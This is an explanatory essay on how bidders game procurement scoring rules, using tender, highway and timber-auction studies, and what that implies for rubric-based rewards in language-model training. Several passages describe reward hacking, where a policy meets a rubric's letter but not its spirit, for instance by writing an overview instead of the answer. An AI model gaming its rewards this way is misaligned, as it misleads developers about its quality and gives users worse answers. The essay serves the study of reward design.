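# How bidders game multi-attribute scoring rules and what that implies for rubric rewards

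## How tenders and model answers are turned into points

In a multi-attribute tender, the buyer scores each bid on price and quality and gives the contract to the bid with the highest total. The buyer is usually a public body, such as a city that needs its schools cleaned or a hospital that needs a scanner. The scoring rule is the formula that combines price and quality into one total, and in the European Union the buyer has to publish it in advance. Bidders therefore know what earns points, and some have found ways to earn them without giving the buyer anything extra.

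Since 2025, developers of language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) have trained them with rubric rewards, which work much like the scoring rules used in tenders. Each training question comes with a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A second model checks the answer against the list, and the weighted share of criteria met becomes the reward, the number that training is designed to increase. Because the arithmetic is so similar, the long experience with gamed tenders might help predict how models will exploit rubrics and which remedies are worth trying. The comparison might also mislead, since a model in training differs from a firm that wants a contract.

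### How a public tender runs

*A Comparative Study of Formulas for Choosing the Economically Most Advantageous Tender* (Stilger, Siderius and Van Raaij, 2017) uses a standard division of purchasing into six phases. The buyer writes specifications, selects a supplier, signs a contract, places orders, chases delivery and evaluates the outcome. The scoring rule is used only to select the supplier.

To make that selection, the buyer publishes a notice listing the criteria it will score and the maximum points for each. Firms submit sealed bids, so none of them sees a rival's price before the deadline. The buyer rejects any bidder that misses a minimum requirement, scores the rest, and awards the contract to the one with the highest total. The winner does the cleaning and gets paid only after the award, so the points are given for a quoted price and a set of promises.

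Much of what an outsider would call quality earns no points because it is already a minimum requirement. Stilger and colleagues explain that buyers reserve points for aspects on which competitors differ, such as technical merit, environmental characteristics or after-sales service.

### Adding up a bid

The usual scoring rule is a weighted sum. If a tender has n criteria, a bid's total is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

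where w is the weight of a criterion, in points, and s is the bid's score on that criterion, from 0 to 1.

Suppose a city wants its schools cleaned and makes price worth 40 points and quality 60. It splits the quality points into 40 for the cleaning plan and 20 for staff training. For price, it announces that a bid of €800,000 or less gets all 40 points, a bid of €1,200,000 or more gets none, and the points fall in a straight line in between. Each extra €10,000 then costs a bidder one point. Two firms bid:

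| Criterion | Bid A | Bid B |
|---|---|---|
| Price (40) | €900,000: 0.75 × 40 = 30 | €1,000,000: 0.50 × 40 = 20 |
| Cleaning plan (40) | 0.75 × 40 = 30 | 0.90 × 40 = 36 |
| Staff training (20) | 0.60 × 20 = 12 | 0.75 × 20 = 15 |
| Total (100) | 72 | 71 |

Bid A wins by a point. If the bids and weights stay the same but each bid's price score becomes 40 times the lowest price divided by its own price, Bid B wins instead. Bid A, the cheapest, gets the full 40 points for price and a total of 82. Bid B gets 40 × 0.9 = 36 and a total of 87.

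The two price formulas belong to different families:

- Absolute scoring: the points for a bid depend only on that bid.
- Relative scoring: the points for a bid depend on other bids, for example on the lowest price offered.

Relative scoring has a peculiarity of its own, rank reversal, in which adding or removing a losing bid changes the winner.

The example also shows why the law requires buyers to publish the scoring rule before bids come in. A buyer who could choose the formula after opening these two bids could choose the winner. As Stilger and colleagues describe it, EU procurement law requires criteria to be objective, transparent and non-discriminatory. The buyer must publish them with their relative weights in the contract notice, which appears in an EU-wide online register, and must also make the evaluation method public. Once these are published, the buyer can no longer adjust the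 scoring to favour a particular bidder.

Most tenders have a winner that most formulas would pick, but a fair number do not. Stilger and colleagues applied 27 formulas to 382 real tenders from 2011 and 2012, taken from the database of Negometrix, a Dutch procurement firm. Any two formulas picked the same winner in 62 to 100 percent of the tenders, depending on the pair. Agreement on the full ranking of the bids fell as low as 20 percent.

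When points are added up, a high score on one criterion makes up for a low score on another, so in principle a bid with a quality score of zero can still win if it is cheap enough. Such a bid could not beat Bid A under the city's rule, because price yields at most 40 points. But the weight of price in the 382 tenders ranged from 20 to 95 percent, and at 95 percent, quality hardly affects who wins.

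### Adding up an answer

Language models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a procedure scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can score the answer by comparing it with a known solution or running the code, but no such program exists for medical advice or essays.

The older workaround was to collect many human preferences between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict them. Wolfe lists the drawbacks in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, an overview for practitioners. The preference data is expensive, the reward model can reward superficial features such as length and formatting, and the developer loses fine control over what counts as good.

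A rubric makes the criteria visible again. The term comes from educational measurement (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*), and a rubric resembles a teacher's marking scheme. AI researchers first used rubrics to test finished models. One well-known example is HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, each with its own criteria written by physicians. Researchers then made a small change and used the same kind of list as a training reward.

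The model in training is the policy, and the model that checks its answers is the judge (some papers say verifier). In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out, every prompt has its own criteria. A positive weight marks something the answer should do and a negative weight something it should avoid. The judge returns yes or no for each criterion. The reward is then

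R = (weights of the positive criteria met + absolute weights of the negative criteria avoided) ÷ (sum of all absolute weights)

The division keeps R between 0 and 1, so that a prompt with seven criteria and a prompt with thirty give comparable rewards.

Take a patient who uses warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks whether ibuprofen is all right for back pain. An invented rubric might have four criteria:

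- The answer warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding (+10).
- It tells the patient to ask a doctor or pharmacist first (+6).
- It names a safer painkiller to ask about (+4).
- It tells the patient to skip warfarin doses (−5).

The absolute weights add up to 25. An answer that gives the warning and the referral, omits the alternative and makes no change to the warfarin earns 10 + 6 + 0 + 5 = 21 points, a reward of 21 ÷ 25 = 0.84.

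Under this formula, a blank page scores 5 ÷ 25 = 0.20 because it contains no bad advice. As in a tender, points gained on one criterion can also make up for points lost on another. An answer that meets all three positive criteria but also includes advice to skip doses, which could lead to a clot, scores 20 ÷ 25 = 0.80. It ranks above a harmless answer that gives the warning and the alternative but omits the referral, which scores 19 ÷ 25 = 0.76. A doctor would surely want a heavier penalty for the dangerous advice, but whoever writes the rubric has to include one.

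The formula varies between papers. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, avoid negative weights by phrasing each pitfall positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), which gives the same arithmetic. They assign fixed weights of 1.0 to essential criteria, 0.9 to pitfalls, 0.7 to important criteria and 0.3 to optional ones. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses equal weights, so the reward is the share of criteria met. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, use a program to check objective criteria such as word counts and send the rest to a judge.

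Gunjal and colleagues also test a method they call implicit aggregation, which replaces the weighted sum with a single mark from 1 to 10 that the judge gives after seeing the whole rubric. In their experiments, this did better overall than the explicit weighted sum, which they found easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. Implicit aggregation is less like tender scoring, because no one can state in advance how much a given criterion will contribute to the mark.

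### From points to a changed model: GRPO

A tender ends with a winner. Training has to turn rewards into small changes in the policy, and the method that recurs in work on rubrics is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It goes like this:

1. Take a prompt and let the policy write several answers to it. Gunjal and colleagues used 16.
2. Have the judge score each answer against the rubric, which gives each a reward R.
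3. Compute each answer's advantage: A = (R − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.
4. Adjust the policy so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.
5. Move on to other prompts and repeat, many times over.

Training keeps the adjustment small in two ways. It limits how far a single update can shift the probability of any piece of text, and it penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

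Here is a group of four answers to the warfarin question, scored with the rubric above:

| What the answer does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Warning and referral | 0.84 | +0.82 |
| Warning, referral and alternative, plus the advice to skip doses | 0.80 | +0.57 |
| Warning and alternative | 0.76 | +0.32 |
| Referral only | 0.44 | −1.70 |

The group's mean score is 0.71, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. Training would make the answer with the dangerous advice more likely, because it scores above the mean, and would strongly penalize the answer that only sends the patient to a pharmacist. GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole answer, so it reinforces the sentence about skipping doses as much as the sentence with the warning. Training over many groups should correct this, because the same answer without the bad sentence would score a perfect 1.00. But the policy has to produce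 that better answer before GRPO can reinforce it.

The rubric reward is an absolute score, since it depends on one answer only. The advantage is a relative score.

Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences when the scores are close together. Suppose three answers score 0.84 and one scores 0.80. The lowest answer gets an advantage of −1.73, about the same as the poor answer in the table. Once a policy's answers have become alike, a minor criterion can therefore steer training as strongly as a major one did earlier. If all the answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Some developers leave out the division. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, computes the advantage in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) as the reward minus the group mean.

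### Where rubric rewards came from and who uses them

Wolfe traces the idea to methods such as Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers to every prompt against the same written list of principles. Two papers from July 2025 used criteria specific to each prompt and trained models on the resulting scores.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI took about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts and had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each, working from a reference answer. They then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO. Compared with training on a judge's plain 1-to-10 rating, the best rubric-trained variant scored up to 31 percent higher (in relative terms) on HealthBench and 7 percent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The HealthBench figure deserves some caution because GPT-4o-mini was both the judge in training and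 the grader of the final answers, so a policy that had merely learned its weaknesses would also have scored well. The much smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond does not have that problem.

The other was *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025). Its checklists consist of yes-or-no questions drawn from 130,000 real user instructions, each with an importance weight from 0 to 100. The judge answers each question with a number from 0 to 100 instead of yes or no, and the method averages 25 such numbers per question to reduce noise. Where a program can check an item, its result counts too. The weighted average determines which of two answers is better, and the policy trains on those pairs with direct preference optimization, which needs no group of answers and no advantage. Of the kinds of automatic feedback compared, only the checklists improved the model on all five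 benchmarks.

Rubrics have since grown in number and length. In January 2026, Li and colleagues released about 110,000 prompts with rubrics, covering science, medicine, writing, instruction following and chat, with more than 30 criteria per prompt in medicine and writing. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 69.3 on HealthBench, against 67.2 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. This is impressive, but HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics, so training on rubrics would be expected to help. *DR Tulu* (2025) applied weighted criteria to deep-research models, which look up sources and cite them in a long answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) includes a table of 19 related methods, eight of which train with GRPO, more than with any other algorithm.

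Large commercial models are also trained with rubrics. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that for general tasks every prompt has its own rubric. Its successor, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), drops the conventional reward model for tasks that are hard to verify and relies on rubric-guided data. The policy also acts as the judge on those tasks, which in a tender would mean a bidder marking its own bid. Shan and Shao also name Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 as models whose developers build rubric-like criteria into training or data preparation. All five models come from Chinese companies. Developers often document such practices only in part, so it is hard to say how much of today's training uses rubrics.

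### What counts as gaming

Gaming means raising the score without raising the value it is meant to measure, which may even fall. In a tender, that value is what the buyer gets for the money it ends up paying. For a rubric reward, it is how good the answer is for the person who asked. Machine-learning researchers usually call this reward hacking. Shan and Shao describe a policy that satisfies the letter of the criteria while violating their spirit. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* mentions an early case in which models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself.

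Chasing points is not gaming in itself. A scoring rule exists to make bidders chase points. Under the city's rule one point is worth €10,000, and Stilger and colleagues count it as an advantage of absolute formulas that bidders can work out such values for themselves. (They often cannot predict their whole score, because evaluators mark many quality criteria only after the bids are in.)

Suppose the city gives 4 of its training points for certifying every cleaner. Bidder B can do this for €25,000. It adds the cost to its price, loses 2.5 points on price, gains 4 for training, and overtakes Bid A with 72.5 points. The city pays €25,000 for something it had valued at €40,000. A firm that would have to pay €60,000 for the certificates does better to leave them out, which is also better for the city. Both firms have studied the rule closely and done what the buyer hoped. Similarly, a policy that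 learns to warn about bleeding because the warning carries 10 of 25 points has learned something useful.

If Bidder B promises the certificates and never trains anyone, it gains 4 points without doing the training, and everyone would call that gaming. The case is harder if B keeps its promise but the city got its weights wrong. Suppose the certificates improve the cleaning so little that they are worth only €10,000 to the city. B's score still rises by 1.5 points, and the city is €15,000 worse off than without them. B has been honest and followed the rules, but this is still gaming by the definition above, which depends on changes in score and value and not on motive. That makes the definition easier to apply to language models, whose motives are hard to establish. It also means that nobody can tell gaming from a welcome response by the score or the bidder's conduct alone, without a separate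 idea of what the buyer really wanted.

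## Unbalanced bids that exploit mismatched weights

Bidder B's certificates left the city worse off because the city had given them too much weight. In Yeon-Koo Che's 1993 model, the buyer gets the right quality even when firms maximize their scores, provided that the score weights quality by its value to the buyer and that the buyer pays the price it scored. Tenders for roads and bridges often fail the second condition because the buyer ranks bids using estimated quantities of each material but pays for the quantities the job actually takes. A firm that expects the two to differ can adjust its unit prices to profit from the difference.

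### How a bidder chooses quality

Let q stand for the quality a firm offers, p for its price and c(q) for what that quality costs to deliver. The buyer ranks bids by the score S = s(q) − p, where s(q) is the sum of money at which the scoring rule values quality q. The firm's best choice takes three lines to derive:

1. If the firm wins, it earns p − c(q).
2. To reach a given score S, it has to charge p = s(q) − S.
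3. So it earns s(q) − c(q) − S, and whatever S is, the best q is the one that maximises s(q) − c(q).

Against tougher rivals, the firm must cut its price to reach a higher S. It has no reason to change its quality, because S is only a constant subtracted at the end.

If s(q) is the buyer's true value, the firm maximises that value minus the cost of supplying quality q, which gives the efficient quality. It adds quality as long as an extra unit is worth more to the buyer than it costs to supply. Bidder B made the same calculation for its certificates, so the city gained when their weight was right and lost when it was too high. Rubric weights can mislead a policy in a similar way, for instance by giving most of the points to things an answer merely mentions.

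Truthful weights are efficient, but they are not the cheapest for the buyer. Huang and Xia (2019), in *Procurement auctions under quality manipulation corruption*, summarise Che's reasoning. The most efficient firm only has to match the best offer its rival could make, and it keeps the rest of its cost advantage as profit. That advantage grows with quality, so the buyer can shrink it by understating how much it values quality.

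Suppose a buyer values each quality point at €6,000. Supplying q points costs the efficient firm €20 × q² and its rival €40 × q², and each firm knows the other's costs.

| | True weight: €6,000 a point | Understated weight: €4,000 a point |
|---|---|---|
| Quality the efficient firm offers | 150 points | 100 points |
| Its cost | €450,000 | €200,000 |
| Best score its rival could offer | €225,000 | €100,000 |
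| Price it can charge and still win | €675,000 | €300,000 |
| Its profit | €225,000 | €100,000 |
| Buyer's gain (true value minus price) | €225,000 | €300,000 |

With the lower weight, the buyer gets 50 fewer points of quality, which it would have valued above their cost, and the two sides together lose €50,000. But the winner's profit falls by €125,000, so the buyer gains €75,000. This works only if firms believe the published weight. Once the bids are in, the buyer would rather judge them by its true values, and firms that expect this will bid accordingly. A European buyer can more easily convince firms that it will use the published weight, because it has to stick to the rule it published.

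Later work extends the model and finds some limits. Asker and Cantillon (2008), in *Properties of scoring auctions*, let firms differ in many ways at once and show that scoring still serves the buyer better than setting a minimum quality and choosing on price. Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev (2024), in *Scoring and Favoritism in Optimal Procurement Design*, look at quality that firms must pay for before they bid, such as experience. Because losers bear that cost too, quality in the buyer's best symmetric design falls as the number of bidders grows. Huang and Xia find that a buyer may gain by overstating quality if a corrupt evaluator inflates the marks of an inefficient firm.

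Road agencies apply the model in A+B tenders, which Lewis and Bajari studied in 2011. A is the price, and B is the number of days the firm promises multiplied by a daily cost that represents the disruption to drivers. The bid with the lowest sum wins. If the daily cost is right and the firm has to keep its promise, the firm will speed up the work until saving one more day would cost more than the day is worth to drivers.

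The daily rate in the score also has to match the penalty for finishing late. If an agency counts each day as $10,000 in the score but charges only $4,000 for each late day, a firm that needs 100 days but promises 80 improves its score by $200,000 and expects $80,000 in penalties. It can add the $80,000 to its price and still score $120,000 better than if it had promised 100 days. If the penalty were also $10,000 a day, the firm would gain nothing by promising 80.

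### Scoring one set of quantities and paying for another

For each project, engineers at the Massachusetts Department of Transportation (MassDOT) list every task and material and estimate how much of each the job will need. Bidders name a unit price for every item. MassDOT multiplies those prices by its estimates, adds up the results to get each bid's score, and gives the contract to the firm with the lowest score. It then pays the winner's unit prices times the quantities actually used. A bridge repair can have dozens of items, and the quantity used may differ from the estimate for any of them. Economists call this format a scaling auction, and about 40 other US states use it, according to Microeconomic Insights' *The case for scaling auctions when spending on infrastructure*.

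Write b for a unit price, e for an estimated quantity and a for an actual one. Then

score = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + … + bₙeₙ

payment = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + bₙaₙ

A firm can move one dollar of score from item 2 to item 1 by raising b₁ by 1/e₁ and lowering b₂ by 1/e₂. The score stays the same and the payment changes by a₁/e₁ − a₂/e₂. The firm gains whenever item 1 overruns its estimate by a larger proportion than item 2. A shift like this is profitable for some pair of items unless every estimate is off by the same proportion.

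Bolotnyy and Vasserman (2019), in *Scaling Auctions as Insurance*, give an example with two items. MassDOT estimates that a job needs 10 tons of concrete and 20 packs of traffic cones. The bidders have looked at the site and expect it to take 12 tons and 16 packs. One of them would pay $12 for a ton of concrete and $18 for a pack of cones, and has decided to bid a total score of $500. It could reach that score in many ways, including these:

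| Unit prices | Score | Expected payment | Expected profit | Worth to the firm after allowing for risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete $12, cones $19 | $500 | $448 | $16 | $15.98 |
| Concrete $14, cones $18 | $500 | $456 | $24 | $23.80 |
| Concrete $47.78, cones $1.11 | $500 | $591 | $159 | $87.98 |

All of these bids have the same chance of winning. Each dollar of score allocated to concrete brings in an expected 12/10 = $1.20, while each dollar allocated to cones brings in 16/20 = $0.80. So the firm does best to price the cones at about a dollar and the concrete at four times its cost. If it wins with that bid, MassDOT expects to pay $143 more than it would have paid the same firm for the same work at $12 for concrete and $19 for cones.

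### Why bidders stop short of penny bids

A firm that cared only about average profit would go further, bidding $50 for concrete and nothing for cones, for an expected profit of $168. Contractors call a price close to zero a penny bid. Firms that dislike risk have a reason to bid less extremely, because the profit from a lopsided bid depends more on the actual quantities. If the job needs 10 tons of concrete instead of 12, a firm that bid $47.78 for concrete earns about $72 less than it expected, while a firm that bid $14 earns $4 less.

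The last column of the table puts a price on this risk. It shows the certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed sum that the firm would value as highly as the uncertain profit. For each item, Bolotnyy and Vasserman calculate it as

expected quantity × markup − (γ ÷ 2) × variance of the quantity × markup²

where the markup is the unit price minus the firm's cost. The number γ measures how much the firm dislikes risk and is 0.05 here. The variance is 2 for concrete and 1 for cones. For the bid of $14 and $18 this gives 12 × 2 − 0.025 × 2 × 2² = $23.80, with nothing to add for the cones because their markup is zero.

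Expected profit grows in proportion to the markup, but the penalty for risk grows with its square, so beyond some point a further shift no longer benefits the firm. At a score of $500, that point is close to the full penny bid, which by the same formula is worth $87.70 to the firm, only 28 cents less than the best bid. Limiting the shift matters more when there is more money to allocate. In a set of slides, Bolotnyy and Vasserman (2022) repeat the calculation for a score of $1,000. A near-penny bid of $98 and $1 is then worth $383, compared with $495 for a bid of $50 and $25, even though the near-penny bid has the higher expected profit.

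### What firms did with timber, bridges and roads

The US Forest Service sells standing timber in much the same way, except that the firms pay. It surveys a tract and announces the estimated volume of each species. Firms bid a price per unit for each species, and the highest total at the announced volumes wins. The winner pays its bid prices on the wood it actually removes. A clever firm therefore bids high on species that the Forest Service has overestimated, because it will pay that price on less wood than the score assumes.

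Suppose the announcement lists the timber as half Douglas fir and half western hemlock, but the firm's own survey suggests 60 percent fir. A bid of $100 for each species scores $100 a unit, and so does a bid of $50 for fir and $150 for hemlock. The firm expects to pay $100 a unit under the even bid and $90 under the skewed one.

Athey and Levin (2001), in *Information and Competition in U.S. Forest Service Timber Auctions*, tested whether firms do this. They matched bids from 697 auctions in Oregon and Washington between 1976 and 1990 with records of what the winners later cut. All the auctions had open bidding and two main species. The estimated shares of the two species were off by more than five percentage points in 45 percent of the sales, so there were errors for bidders to exploit.

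In the 480 sales where the Forest Service's estimate was off by more than 2.5 points, the winner had skewed its bid substantially in the profitable direction 233 times and in the wrong direction 138 times. In the 217 sales where the estimate was nearly right, the counts were about equal, at 87 and 82. This is good evidence that firms knew something the Forest Service did not, because a firm that skewed out of habit would have done no better when the errors were large. Their knowledge was still far from perfect, since winners skewed the right way only 58 percent of the time over the whole sample.

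Bolotnyy and Vasserman (2023) had more detailed data for Massachusetts. The published version of their study covers 440 bridge projects, with a median of 67 items each. For every item, they had the estimated quantity, the quantity used, each firm's price and MassDOT's estimate of the market price. Firms charged more, relative to the market price, for items that later overran their estimated quantities. This pattern held for each of the top five bidders and was strongest for the winners. Firms also put less of their revenue on items whose quantities were hard to predict, as risk-averse firms would, and they rarely made penny bids even though MassDOT had never seriously punished one.

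High prices and overruns may also be linked because a contractor that wins with a high price for an item then uses more of it. MassDOT limits this by requiring an on-site manager to approve changes, but Microeconomic Insights points to some suspicious cases among items with substitutes, such as signs for diverting traffic. Winners had bid very low on some of these items and then never used them.

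Bidding on road projects in Vermont shows a similar pattern. Jung, Lamarche and colleagues (2019) studied all 312 construction projects that the state's transport agency auctioned between May 2004 and December 2009, with 50,465 item prices. They estimated each firm's costs from its bids. At the median, firms raised their markups by 10 to 17 percent on items whose quantities later increased and lowered their markups on items whose quantities stayed the same.

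When quantities change, buyers pay for disruption as well as for skewed bids. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014), a study of highway paving contracts in California, found that firms respond strategically to the prospect of changes, but that their main concern was the disruption. A contractor whose plans change has to negotiate and to move crews and machines around. Bajari and colleagues estimate these adaptation costs at 7.5 to 14 percent of the winning bid. Jung and colleagues report the result as $2.20 in adaptation costs for each dollar of added work, and say that firms that see changes coming raise their bids to cover it. A buyer with poor estimates would therefore pay more even if every firm priced every item honestly.

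### How much of the gain competition takes back

The extra $143 in the concrete example assumes that the firm bids $500 however it sets its prices. But if all the bidders can see that concrete will overrun, they can all skew their bids and will compete by lowering their scores. Bolotnyy and Vasserman calculate that if the firms in the example did not mind risk, MassDOT would pay an expected $326.76 whether its estimates were faulty or perfect. With the example's risk-averse firms, it would pay $317.32 with faulty estimates and $296.26 with perfect ones. The loss that remains after competition is what firms charge for bearing risk.

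The timber data fit this explanation well. When the Forest Service's error grew by five percentage points, the gap between what the winner bid and what it paid widened by about $4 per thousand board feet of timber. The winning bid, which averaged around $125, rose by $3.22. The Forest Service therefore lost about 76 cents, which is too little to distinguish statistically from zero.

On average, the Forest Service collected about 9 percent less than the winning bid, or $36,486 less per sale. Athey and Levin attribute $27,151 of this to tracts that yielded less timber than estimated and only $9,335 to the way firms had spread their prices. Policymakers had focused on a different problem, that a losing bid might have brought in more money than the winning one. This was true in 17 percent of the sales and cost $5.39 million in total, or 1.7 percent of revenue. Athey and Levin doubt that the Forest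 Service could have recovered that sum, because firms would have bid differently under any other rule.

MassDOT does not seem to overpay much on average either. In the median bridge project, with an estimated value of $1.79 million, it paid about $15,000 more than the same quantities would have cost at its own estimates of market prices. On average, it paid $27,000 less than those estimates. Projects varied widely, and in a quarter of them it paid over $275,000 more.

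In Vermont, by contrast, Jung and colleagues conclude that skewing raised firms' profit margins and added significantly to the state's costs. The number of bidders may explain part of the difference. Vermont got 846 bids on 312 projects, fewer than three per project, while the Massachusetts projects averaged 6.55 bidders and the timber sales about six. With two or three bidders, a firm is under less pressure to pass its gains from skewing on to the buyer through a lower total bid.

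### Weights as prices

In the cases so far, firms skewed their bids because they knew the buyer's estimates were wrong. Hernández-Chanto and Rivera Mora (2024, revised October 2025) argue in *Optimal Scaling Auctions* that firms would skew their bids even if the buyer knew as much as they did. They start by comparing a firm to a shopper whose budget is the firm's target score. If the target is $500 and the estimates are 10 tons of concrete and 20 cones, each extra dollar on the price of a ton of concrete uses up $10 of the budget, and each extra dollar on the price of a cone uses up $20. The estimated quantities, which are the weights in the score, are like the prices a shopper faces.

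When a shop raises the price of a product, customers buy less of it because other products are now relatively cheaper and because they are a little poorer. Hernández-Chanto and Rivera Mora prove that the second effect disappears in a scaling auction, because competition leaves each firm equally well off whatever weights the buyer chooses. Only the first effect, substitution, remains, so if the buyer raises the weight of one item and leaves the others alone, every firm lowers its price for that item.

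The concrete example can illustrate this. Start with the best bid from before, which was worth $87.98 to the firm. Now let the engineers correct their estimates, and let the firm look for the lowest score that still leaves it with $87.98:

| Estimates used in the score | Price of concrete | Price of cones | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tons, 20 packs | $47.78 | $1.11 | $591 |
| 12 tons, 20 packs | $33.32 | $9.06 | $545 |
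| 12 tons, 16 packs | $13.62 | $22.32 | $521 |

Raising the weight of concrete from 10 to 12 cuts its price by about $14. Correcting the cones as well brings both prices close to cost. MassDOT saves about $70 without making the firm worse off, because it no longer has to compensate the firm for the risk of a lopsided bid. Hernández-Chanto and Rivera Mora prove more generally that weights proportional to the expected quantities give the buyer the lowest expected payment. Their proof assumes that firms have the same cost per unit and differ only in their fixed costs. Bolotnyy and Vasserman let unit costs differ, and in that case the result may not hold exactly.

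Even in the last row, the firm does not mark up the two items equally. It adds $1.62 to the concrete and $4.32 to the cones, because the quantity of concrete is harder to predict. Hernández-Chanto and Rivera Mora construct a more extreme case, in which the weights are right, everyone has the same information, and the best bid still puts a negative price on the most uncertain task. Such a bid does the buyer no harm on average. When the weights equal the expected quantities, the score is the expected payment, so changing the individual prices without changing the score does not change what the buyer expects to pay. The firm is insuring itself against uncertain quantities, which is not gaming by the definition used here.

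A buyer therefore cannot identify gaming from the prices alone. A bid of four times cost for concrete may exploit a bad quantity estimate, while a strange price on another item may only be a hedge. To tell them apart, the buyer needs to know what quantities the job will actually take. If it knew that, it could use those quantities in the score and remove the problem.

### What a fixed price would cost

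A buyer could also end skewing by agreeing on one fixed sum for the whole job, known as a lump-sum contract. The winner then gets the same money however much concrete it needs, so it gains nothing by shifting prices between items, and it saves money by not wasting concrete. But it also carries all the risk and will charge for that.

Bolotnyy and Vasserman estimated the costs and risk aversion of the Massachusetts firms and simulated how they would bid under other rules. Moving to lump-sum contracts would raise MassDOT's spending by 42 percent in the median auction. The increase would be 96 percent if the same firms took part, but the added risk would drive away weaker firms. The marginal bidder under a lump sum would be 20 percent more cost-efficient and 28 percent less risk-averse than under the current rules.

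These results come from a model and depend on how much firms dislike risk and how they decide whether to bid. Lump sums still cost more than the existing system when Bolotnyy and Vasserman assumed the worst about contractors, that every profitable overrun happened because the contractor chose to use more of an item it had priced high. Lump sums prevent this abuse, but accounting for that cut their extra cost by only about 30 percent. Letting firms renegotiate the fixed price afterwards helped much more, but still left lump sums 8.5 to 14 percent more expensive than the existing system, depending on bargaining power.

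So skewing is partly a side effect of an arrangement that saves the buyer money. Under a scaling auction, the state pays for every ton used, which protects the contractor from overruns. The contractor can reduce its risk further by spreading its markups. Vasserman told Murray (2023), in an article for Stanford's business school, that contractors "behave like asset managers."

How general this is depends on the job. In the model of Hernández-Chanto and Rivera Mora, scaling auctions beat fixed prices only if the costs that vary with quantity are large compared with fixed costs. Florida's transport department follows a similar rule of thumb, using fixed prices for pavements and fences and unit prices for earthworks and movable bridges. Hernández-Chanto and Rivera Mora also find that a mixture, in which each firm bids an upfront payment as well as unit prices, would do better than either.

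The benefit of more accurate quantity estimates is less certain than the concrete example suggests, because the firm in that example already predicted the quantities correctly on average and had nothing to learn from better estimates. If uncertainty about quantities disappeared and firms' predictions stayed the same, MassDOT would spend 14.5 percent less in the median auction. But publishing exact quantities would also correct the firms' predictions. Bolotnyy and Vasserman find that firms would stop making the mistakes that now sometimes work in the state's favour, and that spending would then rise by nearly 2 percent. Evidence from Indiana points the other way. Hernández-Chanto and Rivera Mora cite a 2023 study by Fok, who estimated that preventing firms from learning more about projects would increase costs by a similarly small 1.62 percent.

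### Rules against skewed bids

Many buyers have rules against unbalanced bids. MassDOT, for example, reserves the right to reject heavily skewed ones. Bolotnyy and Vasserman report that it has never successfully enforced this rule, and that most bids are skewed enough to trigger it. It is hard to reject one bidder under a rule that most of the others have also broken. A few times, MassDOT responded to suspicious bids by cancelling the auction and revising the specification, after which the same firms could bid again.

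In 2017 MassDOT considered requiring a minimum price for every item, which would have ruled out penny bids. Bidders protested and defeated the proposal. In slides from 2022, Bolotnyy and Vasserman estimated that a minimum of 25 percent of the market price would have saved about 3.2 percent, although they later revised other estimates from the same model.

The Forest Service preferred to limit the bids themselves. In some forests during the 1980s, firms could bid above the minimum price only on species that made up more than a quarter of the volume. From 1993, the ratio of a firm's bid to the minimum price for any one species could be at most twice the ratio of its average bid to the average minimum. An official can check this cap with simple arithmetic, without judging the firm's intent. Some construction contracts instead adjust the payment, reopening a unit price if the actual quantity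 differs too much from the estimate, which removes part of the gain from predicting the difference.

Hernández-Chanto and Rivera Mora think that agencies should allow skewed bids, because a ban would also stop firms from insuring themselves, and firms would charge more to compensate. Their case is strongest where the estimates are good. Where the estimates are poor and only two or three firms bid, as in Vermont, a limit on extreme prices may be worth the lost insurance. None of these studies has measured that trade-off directly.

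## Scores that depend on the other bids

Relative scoring rates each bid against the others, so a bid's score can change even if the bid itself doesn't. A firm can therefore win or lose a contract because of another firm's bid, even if that bid had no chance of winning.

### How a losing bid changes the winner

The most common relative formula gives the cheapest bid full points for price and every other bid a proportion of them:

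price points = maximum points × lowest price ÷ own price

Suppose a city is hiring consultants and awards up to 40 points for price and 60 for quality. Firm A asks for €100 an hour and gets 52 points for quality. Firm B asks for €80 and gets 45. Then Firm C enters at €40 and gets only 10 points for quality.

| Bid | Total without C | Total with C |
|---|---|---|
| A: €100, quality 52 | 32 + 52 = 84 | 16 + 52 = 68 |
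| B: €80, quality 45 | 40 + 45 = 85 | 20 + 45 = 65 |
| C: €40, quality 10 | | 40 + 10 = 50 |

C comes last by 15 points, but its bid turns B's narrow win into a loss to A. C's price is half the previous lowest, which halves the price points of both other firms and shrinks B's lead on price from 8 points to 4. A keeps its 7-point lead on quality.

C also changes how much money a quality point is worth. Without C, the €20 price difference between A and B counts for 8 points, so one quality point makes up for €2.50. With C, the same €20 counts for 4 points, so one quality point makes up for €5. C's losing bid therefore doubled what the city was willing to pay for quality, even though the city kept to its published weights of 40 and 60.

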